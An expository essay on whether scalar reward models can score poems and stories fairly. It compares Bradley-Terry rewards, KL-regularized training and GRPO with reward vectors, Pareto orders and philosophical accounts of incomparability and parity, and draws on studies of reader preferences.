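# Vector-valued rewards and partial orders as alternatives to scalar scoring of creative output

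## What a single reward score assumes

After training a language model on a large body of existing text, developers commonly use reinforcement learning to make its answers suit the people who use it: the model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The score is usually a scalar reward, or one number per output. A single number does little harm in arithmetic, where an answer is right or wrong. Using one for poems and stories requires a stronger assumption, that any two works can be ranked against each other or judged equal, whatever their kind. Researchers have proposed alternatives such as a reward vector, which keeps a separate number for each criterion, and a partial order, which ranks some pairs of works and leaves the rest unranked. The effect of these alternatives depends on where the single number comes from.

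### Fitting a score to people's choices

Many readers can say which of two poems they prefer, but few could say whether a poem deserves 6.8 or 7.1. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long account of deep learning theory, comparisons are often easier to give and more reliable than numbers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for turning comparisons into scores. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human labeler picks one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such picks to assign each answer a number. It is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single value.

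The Bradley-Terry model, a classical statistical model of paired comparisons, links the numbers to the choices. If outputs y₁ and y₂ have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 0.1 gives 52.5%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. Because only the differences matter, adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice.

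A scalar reward must either rank or tie every pair of outputs. The ranking is also transitive, so if Q beats P and R beats Q, then R beats P. The Bradley-Terry model also determines how often R should beat P. Suppose 73% of readers prefer poem Q to poem P, and 73% prefer poem R to poem Q. Each preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1, the gaps add up to 2, and the model predicts that 88% prefer R to P, even if nobody has compared those two. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), real preferences violate both transitivity and the assumption that only reward differences matter.

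When readers split evenly between two poems, a single reward score doesn't show whether they were indifferent or divided. A hundred readers may find a sonnet and a prose poem equally good and choose at random, or fifty may love the sonnet and dislike the prose poem while the other fifty feel the reverse. Both cases produce a 50–50 record, and a reward model that fits this record gives the two poems equal scores. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward model as compressing many dimensions of evaluation into one score, and identifies a related risk. If most winning answers share a trait such as high detail, the reward model may give that trait more weight everywhere, including where it is irrelevant. A preference for detail learned from travel advice could then raise the score of a haiku with too much detail.

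Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small gap between two scores implies only a slight preference. If two poems score 1.0 and 1.1, about 52 or 53 readers in a hundred would pick the second, which most people would call no real difference. But problems arise when a developer trains a model to raise the score.

### How training enlarges a small gap

A model that chased the score without restraint could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The standard objective is

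average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving away. The best possible solution has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

The ideal trained model, π*, produces output y with a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by an exponential of its reward. This follows because the objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the trained model and π*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest only at π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves the general result, including uniqueness.

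If the reference model would write two poems equally often and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 1.1, everything cancels except the difference in scores. The odds in favor of the higher-scoring poem are then exp(0.1/β).

| β | Odds for the poem scored 1.1 | Its share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 to 1 | over 99.99% |

At β = 1, the ideal model writes the two poems in the same proportion as Bradley-Terry readers would choose them. Any smaller β exaggerates the readers' preference, and at β = 0.01 a reward gap that hardly any reader would notice is enough to make the model write the higher-scoring poem almost every time. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate that the same gap gives odds of 2.6 × 10⁴³ to 1 at β = 0.001, a value they describe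 as commonly used. A larger β softens the effect but leaves more probability on poor outputs.

Giving the two poems equal scores does not make them equally likely either. The exponential terms cancel, so the odds stay the same as in the reference model for any β. If the reference model wrote rhymed quatrains fifteen times as often as prose poems, the ideal trained model would too. Actual training can skew the output further. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which had been the more likely answer from the start.

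These findings are hard to reconcile with the view of Rafailov and colleagues, who in 2023 described the KL penalty as a way to keep outputs diverse and prevent collapse onto single high-reward answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward, and argues that the penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning to succeed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reason why a trained model may end up narrower than π*. A real network cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, and the easiest way for it to score highly is to put nearly all its probability on a few valid outputs.

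Open-ended writing shows less of this effect than the table suggests, at least in the one creative test that GX-Chen and colleagues ran. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on ordinary chat prompts and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave. The count went from 4.01 before training to 3.96 with one standard algorithm and 3.88 with another, changes well inside the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while variety in wording rose. The formula shows the direction in which training pushes and where perfect optimization would end, but a run may stop long before it gets there.

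Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the two algorithms in that test, rescales the gaps between rewards. For each prompt, the model generates a group of outputs. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the others generated for the same prompt.

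If the two poems form their own group, their average score is 1.05, the standard deviation is 0.05, and their advantages are −1 and +1. Scores of 1 and 9 would give the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that a group of two preserves only the sign of the difference. Larger groups keep the relative spacing but still lose the overall scale, so eight poems scored between 1.0 and 1.1 get advantages as large as eight spread in the same pattern from 1 to 9. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on image generation, uses the term "illusory advantage" for the way near-identical scores become strong training signals. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested leaving out the division by the standard deviation. This improved both quality and diversity on open-ended tasks with a Bradley-Terry reward, but made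 little difference where rewards were sparse and free of noise.

Some developers want the size of the gap between scores to affect training. *HumorGen* (2026) trains a model to write jokes using Elo ratings, the chess system that turns wins and losses into a number. It at first kept the raw rating gaps because they reflect how strongly judges preferred one joke to another. It also tried replacing the ratings with ranks, spaced evenly from +1 for the best joke to −1 for the worst. Ranks put the same distance between the winner and the runner-up however close the contest was, but they still place every joke on a single scale, as ratings do.

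The exponential formula does not apply unchanged to GRPO. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives a different objective, which for groups of two depends on which output scores higher, not on how much higher. GX-Chen and colleagues also note that GRPO may have estimated the KL penalty with the two distributions swapped. With the swapped penalty, their formula gives odds of about 2.4 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 20 to 1 at β = 0.01 if the two poems are the only possible outputs. Odds of 20 to 1 are far less extreme than 22,000 to 1, but still lopsided for two poems that readers can barely tell apart.

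### Several numbers instead of one

In many tasks the developer starts with several numbers and throws the detail away. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, give the examples of separate test results for a piece of code and separate ratings for each criterion of a good answer. Standard training, they observe, fixes one set of weights and maximizes the weighted sum. A reward vector is the list before anyone adds it up, and each entry is a component. Suppose a panel scores four stories on voice and plot, out of ten:

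| Story | Voice | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 4 |

One output Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. A dominates D because it ties on plot and wins on voice, and C dominates D because it wins on both. The other four pairs are unranked, meaning that the two stories have different vectors and neither dominates. B and D are unranked even though B is five points ahead on plot and only one point behind on voice, because dominance does not depend on the size of a lead. The Pareto front is the set of outputs that no available output dominates, here A, B and C.

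The dominance relation among the four stories is a partial order, which is transitive like a scalar ranking but may leave pairs unranked. Eight complete rankings of the stories are consistent with it. All eight put A and C before D, but the order of A and C varies, and B can be anywhere from first to last.

Scalarization is any function that turns a reward vector into one number, and so replaces the partial order with a complete ranking. An equally weighted average of voice and plot gives A and B 6.5, C 6 and D 4.5. No weighted sum ranks C first, even though no other story dominates it. Using the lower of each story's two scores puts C first with 6, while the other three get 4. Multiplying the two scores produces a tie between A, B and C at 36.

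Small changes in the weights matter as much as the choice of function. Raising the weight on voice from 0.50 to 0.51 gives poem A a score of 6.55 and poem B a score of 6.45, again a gap of 0.1. A model that reached the optimum at β = 0.01, starting from equal reference probabilities, would write A about 22,000 times for every B. That preference would come entirely from a change of 0.01 in a weight that somebody had to choose.

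Keeping the Pareto front postpones that choice and loses little. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on learning with vector rewards, notes that the Pareto set always contains the best option under any scalarization that increases with every component. But the set can grow too large to learn or search. Even with only two components, it contains three of the four stories.

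A and B are unranked because of their scores, but that may not make them incomparable in the philosophical sense, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) trains a model on partial orders and calls responses "incomparable" when the order leaves them unranked, without requiring them to have equal scores. But B and D are also unranked, and many readers would choose B without much thought. It is therefore unclear whether reward vectors and partial orders capture incomparability between two good works, or only that each work scores higher than the other on some criterion.

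The other question is how to choose which output the user receives. A person who asks for a story usually wants one, and the front holds three. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) explains that vector rewards give no full ordering, so developers often assume a function that maps the vector to a scalar. Where they cannot specify one in advance, they leave the choice until the system runs or let the people affected make it. Does something other than a single scale then decide between A and B, or has the reduction to one number only moved from training to the last step?

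## What it means for two good works to be incomparable

Philosophers have long disagreed about why it is hard to choose between pairs like stories A and B, where one scores 9 for voice and 4 for plot and the other the reverse. Their examples are usually careers, desserts and artists. One work may be better without anyone knowing which. The word "better" may be too vague to settle the matter, or the works may stand in some relation other than better, worse or equal. Giving each work a scalar score makes sense on only some of these accounts.

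### Works without a common unit

Two works are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Works can be incommensurable without being incomparable. Things are incommensurable when no common unit measures them in the respect that matters, a definition that Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, applies to everything from careers to apple pie. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang compares achieving a lifetime goal with eating a gourmet meal. The achievement does far more for a person's life, but it is hard to believe that any unit of well-being would make it exactly 6.4 times as good. Similarly, nobody can measure the grief in an elegy and the wit in a limerick on one scale, but a great elegy is still better than a limerick that doesn't scan.

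If two works are incomparable, they have no common unit of value. If they had one, the first work would have more value than the second, less or the same amount, and that would settle the comparison.

Voice and plot have no common unit, so weighting them equally arbitrarily treats one point of voice as worth one point of plot. But a score with arbitrary weights could still put every pair of works in the right order, even if the distances between the numbers meant nothing. The lack of a common unit is therefore too weak an objection to a scalar score, and showing that no score can get the order right requires a different argument.

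The vocabulary varies between authors. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, observes that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for various loosely related ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies the word to pairs in which neither item is better and the two are not equally good, and reserves "incomparable" for pairs with no positive relation.

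Every comparison also needs a respect. Mozart may be better than Michelangelo at chess, at spelling or in creativity, but he is not simply better. For stories the respect might be "goodness as a story", even if that is only a label for a list of qualities that includes voice and plot. The respect has to stay the same throughout an argument, or the effect of switching it could be mistaken for a fact about the works.

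### The small-improvement test

Suppose a judge reads two stories, A and B, and concludes that neither is better. To find out whether they are equally good, we can improve A slightly and call the new version A+.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts premise 3. So A and B are not equally good.
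5. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B and not equally good.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, named this the small-improvement argument and credited Ronald de Sousa with introducing it in 1974. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a version about preferences in a 1958 work by R. Duncan Luce, who attributed it to Howard Raiffa, and a hint of it in Leonard Savage's 1954 work. Joseph Raz made it famous in the 1980s with the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Raz called the possibility of such a one-sided improvement "the mark of incommensurability", but Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, notes that Raz didn't think the mark always appears. Two works could be incomparable even if everything better than one were also better than the other. The test can therefore provide evidence of incomparability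 but can't rule it out.

Under equal weights, A and B tie at 6.5. Suppose A's author fixes some dialogue and cuts a coincidence, and the revised story, A+, scores 9.2 for voice and 4.2 for plot. Its average is 6.7, so it must rank above B. Taking the lower of the two scores, or multiplying them, also ties A with B and puts A+ ahead. Any other way of reducing the scores to one number has the same problem. If a higher number always means a better story, a judge who ranks neither A nor B above the other must give them the same number, and A+ must then get a higher number than both. No scalar score can represent the judgments of someone who ranks A+ above A but does not rank B above or below either of them.

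Ignoring small gaps does not help either. A rule that disregards any gap below 0.5 leaves A+ and B unranked, but it also leaves A+ and A unranked, even though A+ is better on both criteria.

The Bradley-Terry model, which turns readers' choices into scores, has a related difficulty. If it gives A and B equal scores, it predicts that readers will choose A+ over B exactly as often as they choose A+ over A. Suppose 95% of readers prefer A+ to A because it is the same story with better dialogue. The model then predicts that 95% will also prefer A+ to B, even though B is a different story that readers had liked just as much as A. The tie here is a split among many readers rather than one judge's verdict, but the small improvement again shows that tied works are not necessarily interchangeable.

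### Ignorance of a ranking that exists

A sonnet and a prose poem differ in so many ways that a judge who ranks neither above the other may just be unsure. One of them might still be better. Premise 1 would then be false, and a correct scalar score would exist even if nobody could find it. Chang finds this objection powerful and complains that those who rely on the test have not answered it properly.

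Chang's first reply concerns taste. Someone who tries a sharp coffee and a fragrant tea can judge that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. They are the authority on what tastes better to them, so it is hard to see what they could be missing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that the memory of the coffee might fade before the tea arrives, as had happened to him with whiskeys. Chang answered by replacing the drinks with two dresses hanging side by side.

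A skeptic can accept all this and reply that literary merit isn't a matter of one person's taste. Chang's second case is closer to criticism. A hiring committee reads all the written work of two philosophers, collects opinions from around the world and concludes that neither shows more talent. The members believe they have positive evidence that neither is better, rather than just no evidence that one is. Anyone who says they are mistaken has to explain why careful judges make this mistake so regularly. This challenges the skeptic somewhat but isn't decisive, because a difference too small for the committee to detect might leave the members with the same impression.

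Another version of the argument doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. Start with a draft of A so poor that B is clearly better, and improve it one small edit at a time until it is clearly better than B. Suppose no single edit of that size could take a draft from worse than B to better than B. Then some draft is neither better nor worse than B. It can't be equally good either. If it were, half an edit's worth of improvement would make it better than B, and half an edit's worth of damage would make it worse. Those two drafts would differ by only one edit, which contradicts the supposition. So none of the three relations holds between that draft and B.

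Everything now depends on the supposition that one small edit can't make the difference. People say much the same about single hairs and baldness.

### Vagueness in the word "better"

John Broome's *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* defends an account of "better" as a vague word, similar to "bald". A man with thinning hair may be a borderline case, so that it is neither true nor false that he is bald, and counting his hairs wouldn't help because the word has no exact cutoff. The abstract gives the example of two colors, where neither may seem redder than the other and yet they may not seem equally red. On the vagueness view, when two works are incomparable, the claims that the first is better, that it is worse, and that the two are equally good are each neither true nor false. It may still be definitely true that one of the three relations holds.

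Rabinowicz explains why the small-improvement test then no longer shows that two works are incomparable. On a common theory of vagueness, a claim is true if it holds on every acceptable way of making its words precise, and neither true nor false if it holds on some and fails on others. Suppose the acceptable ways of making "better story" precise are weighted sums that put between 0.45 and 0.55 of the weight on voice. A beats B only if that weight is above 0.50, and A+ beats B only if it is above 0.48. Neither comparison is settled, but A+ beats A at every weight, so it is definitely better than A. This is consistent with all of the judge's reactions, even though each way of making "better" precise is an ordinary scalar score.

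Easier cases can be ranked using the same range of weights. If both of A's scores were one point higher, A would beat B at every weighting in the range. B also beats story D, which scored 5 for voice and 4 for plot, even though D's voice score is slightly higher.

Chang replies that hard comparisons, unlike borderline cases, leave people something to argue about. If two people have to sort a borderline man as bald or not bald, each can flip a coin, and they have nothing to dispute if their answers differ. If they disagree about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, they can give reasons, and a coin flip would be a strange way to decide. Defenders of the vagueness view can answer that different weightings are just different ways of making "more creative" precise. Chang responds that people can also argue about weightings, such as whether originality matters more than clarity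 in a philosopher. If the defenders say that some vague words always leave room for argument, she thinks they need to explain this new kind of vagueness.

Rabinowicz finds it disputable whether she succeeds. Chang herself accepts, in a later paper, that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness.

Broome also argues, more ambitiously, that vagueness rules out incomparability. Suppose A and B are incomparable, and A is gradually revised until it is definitely better than B. The border between "incomparable with B" and "better than B" ought to be blurry. For a draft of A on that border, it is false that B is better than the draft, but not false that the draft is better than B. Broome's collapsing principle states that in such a case the draft really is better than B, which means it was not on a blurry border. Incomparability would therefore need a perfectly sharp border,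 which is hard to believe of a word like "better", so Broome rejects incomparability and keeps vagueness.

The weak point is the collapsing principle. In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson derives a contradiction from the principle and any borderline case, and calls the principle "either false or empty". Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker version meant to avoid the most common counterexamples. The vagueness view doesn't need either version. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues without the principle that vagueness explains most of what is puzzling about these cases. That seems the better defense, because we already accept that words are vague, and the range of weights above reproduces the judge's pattern without any new relation between works.

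### Incomparability or parity

Raz accepts the result of the test. Neither the lawyer's career nor the clarinettist's is better, and they are not equally good, so he infers that nothing ranks them. This view is called strict incomparability. The best argument for it is the simple one that once "better", "worse" and "equally good" are ruled out, there seems to be no other way for two things to compare. The variety of values also supports it, since a work that succeeds through voice and one that succeeds through plot may have achieved different things.

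Raz adds that some goods depend on a refusal to compare. People offered money to leave their spouse for a month are typically indignant, and he thinks that seeing companionship and money as incomparable is part of being capable of companionship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang objects that this view makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The argument also applies poorly to stories, because a reader can rank two stories without betraying either.

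Chang accepts that neither work is better and that the two are not equal, but denies that this makes them incomparable in the strict sense. She imagines people who recognize only "better" and "worse" and call two things incomparable whenever neither relation holds. These people have overlooked equality, and those who recognize only "better", "worse" and "equal" may similarly have overlooked a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

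Chang's chaining argument tries to show that some of these pairs are comparable. She assumes that Mozart and Michelangelo pass the small-improvement test for creativity. She then imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect and otherwise the same, and ends with a very bad sculptor whom she names Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang then claims that a small change in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair of very different artists into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor one step above Talentlessi, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and they are not equally creative, some fourth relation must hold between them.

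The argument has the same form as the puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never stops a heap from being a heap. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) examines whether the argument is an instance of that puzzle. Chang argues that the form alone doesn't show the argument is flawed, because reasoning from each natural number to the next has the same form and is sound. She adds that "comparable" doesn't seem to come in degrees as "bald" does, though she admits this may not settle the matter.

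Chang also concedes that the claim about small changes fails if Pareto dominance is the only basis for comparison. For example, B, with 4 for voice and 9 for plot, does not dominate a story that scores 4.1 for voice and 4 for plot. If that story's voice score falls to 4.0, B does dominate it, so a change of 0.1 turns an unranked pair into a ranked one. Chang therefore limits the chaining argument to cases where strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. A and B may be on a par if voice and plot can be balanced in this way; otherwise, they may still be strictly incomparable. Many critics do seem to weigh a thin plot against a remarkable voice, which favors parity, but this is a claim about criticism that the chaining argument cannot establish.

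*Hard Choices* adds a positive description of parity. Two things are on a par when the difference between them has some size but favors neither. Things very different in kind can be on a par if they are "in the same neighborhood" of overall value, as two essays may both deserve a B, one for its originality and the other for its thoroughness. Parity is not transitive, because a work can be on a par with each of two others even when one of those two is better than the other. Equality is transitive, so a tied score is a poor substitute for parity.

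### Rankings within and across genres

Derek Parfit tested these ideas on a literary prize contested by two poets and a novelist, a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, and neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. If the First Poet and the Novelist were exactly equal, the Second Poet would have to be better than the Novelist, but Parfit denies that the Second Poet must be better. He called the First Poet and the Novelist "roughly equal", and later said the imprecision would remain even if the judges knew all the facts.

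In Parfit's case the judges can rank poets against each other but get stuck comparing poetry with fiction. Genre matters because works of the same kind tend to share their strengths, but it doesn't mark a firm boundary, since A and B could both be ghost stories. Some comparisons across genres are easy, because a superb example of one kind is almost always better than a pitiful example of another. A masterly novel is better than a clichéd greeting-card verse, even if great novels are hard to compare with great poems. Chang calls these nominal-notable comparisons, and comparing Mozart with Talentlessi is one of them. They are counterexamples to the view that a difference in kind is enough to make works incomparable.

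Elizabeth Anderson objects to rankings for a different reason. She ties the truth of value judgments to their practical use, so she holds that a comparison that serves no purpose is neither true nor false. She calls the project of ranking all works of art by intrinsic aesthetic value "foolish, boring, and stultifying". Chang replies that people sometimes do have to make comparisons of the kind Anderson thinks pointless. A prize jury is one example, but it only has to rank its shortlist, not all works of art. A scalar reward model, however, implies a ranking of every poem and story it could score, including pairs that nobody has a reason to compare.

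### Five requirements for a scoring method

Each account of the hard pairs has its own consequence for choosing between them.

| Account | How A and B relate | What a reader may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Better, worse or equal, but nobody knows which | Perhaps only one, and the reader can't tell which |
| Vagueness | No definite answer about which of the three holds | Possibly no definite answer |
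| Strict incomparability | None of the three, and no other relation | Either, according to Raz; Chang denies that reason can justify a choice |
| Parity | None of the three, but a fourth relation holds | Either |

The dispute in the third row is about whether choosing an option is justified if it is merely not worse than the others. The economist Amartya Sen accepts that standard in his account of maximization. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that a choice between incomparable options can be justified, on grounds meant to be acceptable to people who think choices must rest on comparisons. Chang replies that "not worse" supports a choice only when it is based on a comparison.

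Being allowed to choose either of two incomparable works can lead to a worse result when choices come in sequence. An editor who holds A+ may swap it for B, since neither is better, and then swap B for A for the same reason, ending up with a worse version of the original story. Broome, writing about careers, answers that someone who chooses B over A+ has also decided against anything worse than A+, and so should keep B unless they repudiate the earlier choice.

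A method for scoring creative work can meet the following requirements whichever account is right. Someone who believes in a hidden ranking can read them as rules for a judge who doesn't know that ranking.

1. Leave some pairs unranked. A method should be able to place neither A nor B above the other without declaring a tie.
2. Survive small improvements. A+ and B should remain unranked, while A+ still ranks above A. A large enough improvement should put the revised story above B.
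3. Tell incomparability from equality. Two copies of A are equally good, so fixing a clumsy line in one makes it better than the other. The same correction need not put A above B, and a method that records both pairs as ties has lost this difference.
4. Rank lopsided pairs. A masterpiece should beat a hopeless piece of work in another genre, even if the weaker piece has a tiny advantage on one criterion.
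5. Settle what may be chosen. Offered A, A+ and B, a reader who can have only one may receive A+ or B but not A, and a detour through B should not bring A back.

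## Where the components of a reward vector come from

Story A's scores of 9 for voice and 4 for plot came from an imaginary panel. A developer training a real model has to choose what to measure and who or what will measure it. Those choices determine which pairs are unranked. If voice and plot scores always rose and fell together, dominance would rank every pair of stories except exact ties. If both scores were random numbers, dominance would leave about half of all pairs unranked for reasons unrelated to the stories.

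### Ratings, checklists, text statistics and readers

The most direct source of components is a person who grades a story on several qualities. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) analyze five collections of such grades. In one, ten creative writing students graded comic stories from 1 to 10 on ten qualities, including plot, humor and originality. In another, experts answered 14 yes-or-no questions adapted from a standard test of creative thinking for each story.

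A checklist of this kind gives each story a vector of 14 ones and zeros. One story dominates another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. A story that passes twelve tests can't be ranked against one that passes three if the second passes even one test that the first fails, so this ordering breaks the requirement to rank lopsided pairs. Marco and colleagues count the passes instead. The count puts the first story well ahead, but it treats any two stories with nine passes as equal, even if they passed different tests.

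Training can require scores for thousands of outputs, so developers often use a language model as the judge. The model receives the story and a definition of one quality, and returns a number. Other measures need no judge. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested several of these on short stories. One of them, the Creativity Index, searches a huge collection of web text for word sequences that also occur in the story. For each length from 5 to 12 words, it computes the share of the story's words that are not in any matching sequence of at least that length, and adds up the eight shares. Perplexity, another of these measures, is high when a language model predicts the story's words badly. Both measures would be very high for a random string of dictionary words.

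Each entry can also be one reader's overall score. The vector then records who liked the story rather than what they liked about it.

### One reader in two minds, or two readers who disagree

Suppose the numbers for A and B come from two readers. Maya gives A a 9 and B a 4, while Tom gives A a 4 and B a 9. The vectors are the same as before, and the stories are still unranked, but neither reader finds the choice hard. A model trained only on Maya's scores could serve her well with a scalar reward. When the components are voice and plot, the conflict is within one reader, who admires A's voice and B's plot and may be unable to put either story first.

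Dominance also means something different when the components are readers: nobody prefers the dominated story, and at least one person prefers the other.

A vector with one score per reader can pass the small-improvement test. If Maya and Tom both score the revised story A+ slightly above A, then A+ dominates A and remains unranked against B. But Maya's own scores still rank A above B, so the vector cannot represent the case where Maya herself finds the two incomparable. A developer who wants to record both kinds of conflict needs a table with a row for each reader and a column for each criterion, and has to keep the individual scores, since adding up each row hides the conflicts within readers and averaging each column hides the disagreements between them.

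### A weight vector for each reader

Marco and colleagues wanted to explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI-written stories while others find that experts strongly prefer human ones. They suspected that the readers valued different things, and tested this on 1,471 stories and 101 readers.

The researchers first measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, vocabulary, the variety of rhetorical devices and how much the sentiment varies. They then added up each reader's ratings of a story and rescaled the totals so that the reader's lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. For every two stories that a reader had scored differently, they recorded the differences in features and which story the reader preferred. They used these pairs to train a separate classifier for each reader.

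The idea behind the method is that reader j values a text according to a weighted sum,

U_j(x) = w_j1 x_1 + w_j2 x_2 + … + w_j17 x_17,

where x_1 to x_17 are the text's features and the w's are the reader's weights. The classifier they chose was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It predicted unseen pairs better than a linear model, probably because taste involves thresholds and interactions between features. Since a random forest has no weights of this kind, they used each feature's importance instead: how much the trees' splits on that feature helped to separate the preferred texts from the others. These importances have no sign. A reader who loves long sentences and one who hates them could have the same vector, so the researchers inferred the direction from the average features of the stories that each group tended to favor.

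Clustering the vectors without any information about the readers' backgrounds produced two groups. In the first, mostly lay readers, choices depended heavily on sentence length, grammatical complexity, vocabulary and ease of reading. In the second, mostly critics and professional writers, thematic variety, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and sentiment mattered more. The creative writing students were spread across both groups.

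| Readers | Texts compared | AI favored |
|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Short film synopses by a small language model and ordinary writers | 57.6% |
| 10 creative writing students | Comic stories by 12 models and human writers | 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | Film synopses by GPT-4 and the fiction writer Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | Stories by three models and from *The New Yorker* | 2.2% |

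The two profiles fit these results. The small model's synopses had longer and more complex sentences than the human ones but scored as easier to read, which suits the lay profile. GPT-4's synopses were cheerful, with an average sentiment of 0.78 compared with 0.05 for Pron's, and their sentiment varied much less. Experts who care about how emotion is handled would probably prefer Pron's.

The table also shows a problem with this explanation. The more expert readers generally saw better human writing, and no group judged another group's stories. A classifier can learn only from features that differ between the texts its reader saw. Sentiment separated Pron from GPT-4 so cleanly that a reader who preferred Pron for another reason could still appear to care about sentiment. The paper describes its data as observational. A better test would have critics and lay readers judge the same stories.

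The method also removes any conflict within a reader at the start by adding up the reader's grades for each story. If a reader gave story A grades of 9 and 4 and story B grades of 4 and 9, both stories would total 13, and the method discards pairs with equal totals. This leaves 101 scalar rewards, one per reader, so the weight vectors describe disagreement between readers but not conflict within any one reader.

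### Several orderings inside one model

Language models used as judges often contradict themselves, for example by preferring joke P to Q, Q to R and R to P. Developers usually treat this as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) that a model's choices may combine several rankings, each consistent in itself. They had seven models compare every pair of jokes from a set of 50 and choose one, and did the same for moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They asked every question in four wordings and with the options in both orders.

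Suppose a model had one score per joke and added independent random noise to each comparison. If it chose P over Q at least half the time and Q over R at least half the time, it would choose P over R at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices broke this rule by more than chance could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

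They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models. For each comparison, the mixture picks ordering k with probability π_k, and the chance of preferring joke i to joke j is

α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) × σ(θ_ik − θ_jk),

where θ_ik is the score of joke i in ordering k and α_k is the chance of a coin flip. Each ordering is transitive, but the mixture need not be. If the rankings PQR, QRP and RPQ are equally likely, P beats Q two times in three, Q beats R two times in three, and R beats P two times in three.

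Such orderings could serve as components without anyone having to name a criterion. Two jokes would be ranked only if all the orderings agreed. The results for jokes are inconsistent, though. Chawla and colleagues measured how many orderings carry substantial weight and found more than one for five of the seven models, with values from 1.6 to 3.5. The fitting procedure had not converged properly for two of those five, including the one with the highest value. When they tested the mixture on joke pairs left out of the fitting, it predicted little or no better than a single ordering.

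The method also found several orderings where only one can be right. One model ranked Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. This reflects confusion about Denver rather than a second way of valuing cities, and confusion could also explain the multiple orderings of jokes. With human answers to the moral dilemmas, the method found something closer to a difference in values. One ordering, with 59% of the weight, tended to favor sparing children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, tended to favor sparing doctors and executives at their expense.

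### When several components amount to one score

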